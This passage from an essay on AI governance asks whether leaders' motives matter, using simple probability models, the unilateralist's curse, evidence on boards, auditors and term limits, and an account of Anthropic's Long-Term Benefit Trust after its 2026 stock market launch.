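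The LessWrong commenter, who denied that power corrupts most people, would choose different numbers. If only 10% of responsibility-driven people abused power, a perfect test would lower the rate of abuse from 59% to 10%. Much of the disagreement about whether motive matters is therefore about how often power corrupts well-meaning people. The Swiss game offers some evidence that motive matters, because honest leaders stayed less selfish than others on average even when they had more power.

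Good motives are less reassuring when several people hold power. If five responsibility-driven people each have an independent 50% chance of abusing their power, the chance that at least one does is 97%. With the commenter's more hopeful 10%, it is still 41%. Five people with a little power each may do less damage than one person with a lot, unless any one of them can cause a disaster alone.

The model counts all abuse as equally bad. If power-seekers commit worse abuses than others do, screening is more useful than these figures imply.

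### Dai's case for institutions

Dai says societies should limit the damage through norms and institutions such as informed consent, boards and the separation of powers. He thinks heroic responsibility weakens these protections, partly because people who accept the idea are in a poor position to criticise others for acting on it, which reduces the social pressure to respect the protections.

In the model, spreading the idea could increase abuse even if it raised the share of people in power who are driven by responsibility. Suppose it raised that share from 30% to 50% but also weakened the limits, so that they prevented a quarter of abuse instead of half. Abuse would rise from 35.5% to about 49%.

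One participant suggested adding a rule against doing anything that a sizeable group would consider very harmful. Dai answered that the rule was untried and that it would be irresponsible to damage existing protections before knowing whether it worked. The participant then doubted that existing institutions make much difference for AI. OpenAI's board crisis supports that doubt, since the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out for even a week.

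If existing boards are that weak, heroic responsibility has less to undermine. But their weakness is also a reason to build better ones, and those would need leaders who respect them. The least certain part of Dai's case is the claim that the idea itself affects how leaders behave. Founders fought their boards long before anyone wrote about heroic responsibility, and nobody has measured whether people who believe in it fight their boards more often.

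### Constrained power

The commenter thought that narrow, constrained power corrupts people less than unconstrained power and attracts more responsible people, because of how other people behave. Billionaires can do something for almost anyone, so many people try to gain leverage over them. Those people also have to worry about the many ways a billionaire might be deceiving them. An engineer who looks after one missile-defence system faces much less of this pressure.

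The explanation is plausible, but the commenter supported it only with examples. It gets some indirect support from the two laboratory experiments in which leaders became more selfish when given an extra, more lucrative option. Field evidence would be hard to interpret because, if constrained power attracts more responsible people, its holders would behave better than billionaires even if neither kind of power changed anyone.

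Narrow power can also be very dangerous, as with someone who can do nothing except launch a missile. AI companies have the opposite problem of broad power, because a general-purpose AI system and the money it earns can serve almost any purpose.

The commenter also pointed out that founders can't simply shut down their companies. A founder who came to think the company was harmful would have to spend years redirecting it, or leave and let someone else take over. Founders may therefore have wide power over most things but little power to stop the company, so keeping their good intentions might not be enough.

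*Temptation*, Hibbard's short note on the dangers of giving a few people control of AI, gives another reason to limit power without trying to read motives. Security planners judge a threat by capability as well as intent. An army of robot soldiers could carry out a coup, so the threat exists even if the country's current leaders are benign.

### Secure, near-absolute power

An essay posted on LessWrong in 2026 argues that a great deal of power might bring out the best in people, provided it is secure. It imagines one person who controls an obedient superintelligent AI and has no rivals left. The argument relies on four premises:

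- Most people wish others more good than harm.
- Circumstances shape how people behave and, over time, their character, so fear and competition make people worse and safety makes them better.
- Rulers have caused most of their subjects' suffering through greed, fear of losing power, and ignorance, and comparatively little through a love of cruelty.
- A ruler with such an AI would have nothing to fear, could make everyone rich at almost no personal cost, and could get honest advice at any time.

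The essay estimates a 90% to 99% chance of a good outcome and a 1% to 10% chance of a very bad one, but stresses that these guesses are uncertain. The author does not call the arrangement safe and would prefer that nobody build such an AI until people understand the problem better. The essay mainly argues that one ruler would be less dangerous than many people who each had an AI that could invent new weapons.

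Some experiments support the part about fear. Maner and Mead found that leaders with a strong wish to dominate worked against their groups only when they might lose their position. But the leaders in the Swiss game could not lose their positions, and more power still made them more selfish. The essay's author could reply that the money was useful to those students, whereas a ruler of the whole economy would have no use for more.

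The essay's opponent in a published debate cited King Leopold II of Belgium as a counterexample. Leopold treated Belgians well and the Congolese horrifically, which suggests that people suffer more when the power difference is larger. The essay attributes his cruelty to the profits from rubber. That reply is fair, but it also means history offers no example of the situation the essay describes.

Ideology is a stronger objection, because a ruler who needs nothing from anyone may still have firm opinions about how others should live. The opponent suggested that such a ruler might force gay people into conversion therapy, or replace humans with creatures the ruler liked better. The ruler might also prefer an AI that always agreed. The essay answers that the ruler would have to ask for flattery explicitly and would remember doing so, but admits in a footnote that leaders tend to avoid people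 who raise difficult questions.

Another reader thought comfort makes people complacent, and asked whether a three-year-old who got everything they wanted would grow into a good adult. The author replied that nobody's values had to change, because ordinary goodwill and enormous resources would be enough. This position is easier to defend than the essay's claim that secure power improves people, but it abandons the most original part of the argument.

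In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar accepts that completely secure rulers would have less reason to repress people. But they would have no incentive to keep serving others' interests once doing so became inconvenient. Even a benevolent ruler might never question their moral views, and Hadshar asks readers to imagine the Victorians' moral blind spots becoming permanent policy.

No current AI leader has secure power. By the essay's own account, competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and anyone who gained secure power would probably have had to win such a competition first. If the outcome was very bad, nobody could remove the ruler. The essay therefore makes a poor case for ignoring motives, because so much would depend on who that person was.

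### Good motives and mistaken beliefs

People can also do great harm without abusing power at all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take the same action alone. All of them want the common good, but each has a slightly different estimate of what the action would do. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, so the group acts too often. The chance that somebody goes ahead with a harmful action is:

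1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Here *N* is the number of people and *p* is the chance that any one of them wrongly thinks the action is good. Suppose the true value of the action is −1 and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of being wrong. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. This happens even though none of them is selfish and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic.

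Bostrom and colleagues give Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project for ethical reasons, as one possible example. In 1939 he realised that a chain reaction might make possible an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he resolved to tell no one. After war broke out he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say this disclosure triggered Britain's atomic bomb project, which probably overstates his role, and they leave open whether it was a mistake. He seems to have had a responsible motive both for staying silent and for speaking.

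The model resembles Dai's picture of several laboratories each deciding that it must build superintelligence to save the world. But the model assumes that it doesn't matter who takes the action, whereas each company thinks the world would be safer if it built superintelligence before its rivals. AI leaders also read the same research and talk to each other, so their errors are not independent. This makes the number of laboratories matter less, but the leaders could all be wrong together.

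Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if the benefit seems to exceed one standard deviation of their error. The group could also vote, or let one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest. In the example above with five people, the tallest would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, and a majority vote would do so about 3% of the time.

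Deciding who votes is a problem because a vote among those who can take the action would favour the optimists. People who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. A vote among AI companies on whether to build superintelligence would have this bias, because most people who think nobody should build it don't start AI companies.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that people who defied the consensus have mostly done good, and that habit, loyalty and punishment already do plenty to make people conform. It cites Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their rule might have done more harm than good in the past, and that it seems to imply Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers about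 the Vietnam War. They add that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

The reply is right about most of life, but its case is weaker for releasing a technology that nobody can take back. Semmelweis's colleagues could stop washing their hands if he was wrong. Tubman and Schindler were rescuing people from regimes that did not care about the common good, and Ellsberg gave the public information so that others could judge the war for themselves. None of these acts is much like an irreversible release, and the case for caution seems stronger for that kind of decision.

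### Boards, evaluators, terms and lots

Several safeguards could reduce harm without anyone judging a leader's motives, but there is very little evidence on how well they work at AI companies. Hadshar says nobody yet knows what would prevent a few people from using AI to take power, because so few people have tried anything.

An independent board can overrule a leader, whatever the leader wants. But OpenAI's experience suggests that a board's legal authority isn't enough when employees and investors side with the chief executive. A board might do better if it had its own source of information and had agreed beforehand with major investors on what would justify dismissing the chief executive. This is only one case, though, and less dramatic disagreements that boards win may never become public.

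Outside evaluators can tell a board or regulator what a company might prefer to hide. The best evidence on how to set them up comes from pollution audits. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard, and the factories polluted less. An AI system's behaviour is much harder to recheck than smoke from a chimney, but evaluators whom an AI company chooses and pays would have the same conflict of interest.

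Dividing control among several people reduces abuse only under some voting rules. In the invented model, one unscreened person abuses power 71% of the time. If five such people decided independently by majority vote, the rate would rise to 85%, because each is more likely than not to choose abuse. If all five had to agree, it would fall to 18%. But requiring unanimity lets one person block something good, as a veto in the United Nations Security Council can. A company could require everyone's agreement to release a dangerous system but allow any one person to pause it, though this would put the company at a disadvantage in a race.

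Term limits give people less time to change in office, which helps preserve whatever screening achieved. But they can also remove a reason to behave well. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2011 that Brazilian mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money than those who could not. A chief executive with a fixed final term might care less about the board's opinion, although a shorter term would also limit the damage they could do.

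Choosing leaders by lot makes it pointless to fake the markers, and the study that combined a lottery with competition found less abuse by overconfident leaders. A lottery doesn't improve anyone's judgement, so it would need to draw from a shortlist of competent people. A power-seeker could try to influence whoever chooses that shortlist.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given an independent trust some control over its board, which may be the most elaborate safeguard of its kind at an AI company. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust's five trustees vote as a unit through a single Class T share, which they cannot sell and which has no economic value to them. When Anthropic created the share, it said the trust would elect a majority of directors within four years. It announced that the trust had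 reached that majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board in 2026.

Anthropic changed its balance of power for its stock market launch on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the seven co-founders decide by majority vote how to use a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on many shareholder matters, including the election of some directors.

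*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust elected four of the seven directors before the change, although one of those seats was vacant. HeadTopics reports that the trust now elects three outright, while the shareholders, and so in effect the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

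Neither side can therefore get a majority on its own. The law professor Jesse Fried said in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally change how the company is governed. The change could still decide a serious dispute. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would need the seventh director's vote. Before the launch, the chief executive could also break a tied vote. If that rule is still in force, leaving the seventh seat empty would help the founders.

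The trust can also be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, a law professor quoted there, warned that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to delay a model for safety reasons. Requiring all seven founders to agree protects the trust more than requiring four would, but people who have worked together for years are unlikely to decide independently.

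The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they are not entirely separate from it. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. It also announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026, had stepped down to take a job there. His experience in law and government is an ordinary reason to hire him, and nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. Still, a waiting period before trustees could join the company would remove doubt about whether such prospects influence them.

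Anthropic's filing justifies the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The votes do protect the company from investors who might want riskier products released sooner, and they spread control among seven people rather than one. But they protect the mission less well from the founders themselves. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the next arrangement for the board begins only when most of the founders have gone, so they will probably keep this power for a long time.

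The trust is not publicly known to have stopped anything the founders wanted. That could mean it has little power, that it settles disagreements privately, or that there have been no serious ones. Publishing the trust agreement, which loops notes was still secret in October 2026, would help outsiders judge the trust's powers. It would help even more to know what the trustees thought when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

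### When limits depend on the people they limit

In the model, limits work equally well on everyone, but powerful people can often weaken them. Hadshar warns that power-seekers in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient, and that government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power instead.

Suppose responsibility-driven leaders leave the limits on their power in place 80% of the time and the others do so 30% of the time. About 30% of the first group and 68% of the second would then abuse their power, a gap of 38 points. Using the imperfect test of motive to choose leaders would now lower the rate of abuse by nearly 8 points, compared with 3 when nobody could remove the limits. So motive matters more when leaders can remove the limits on themselves, and the most useful thing to learn about a candidate may be whether they will accept limits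 they cannot later undo.
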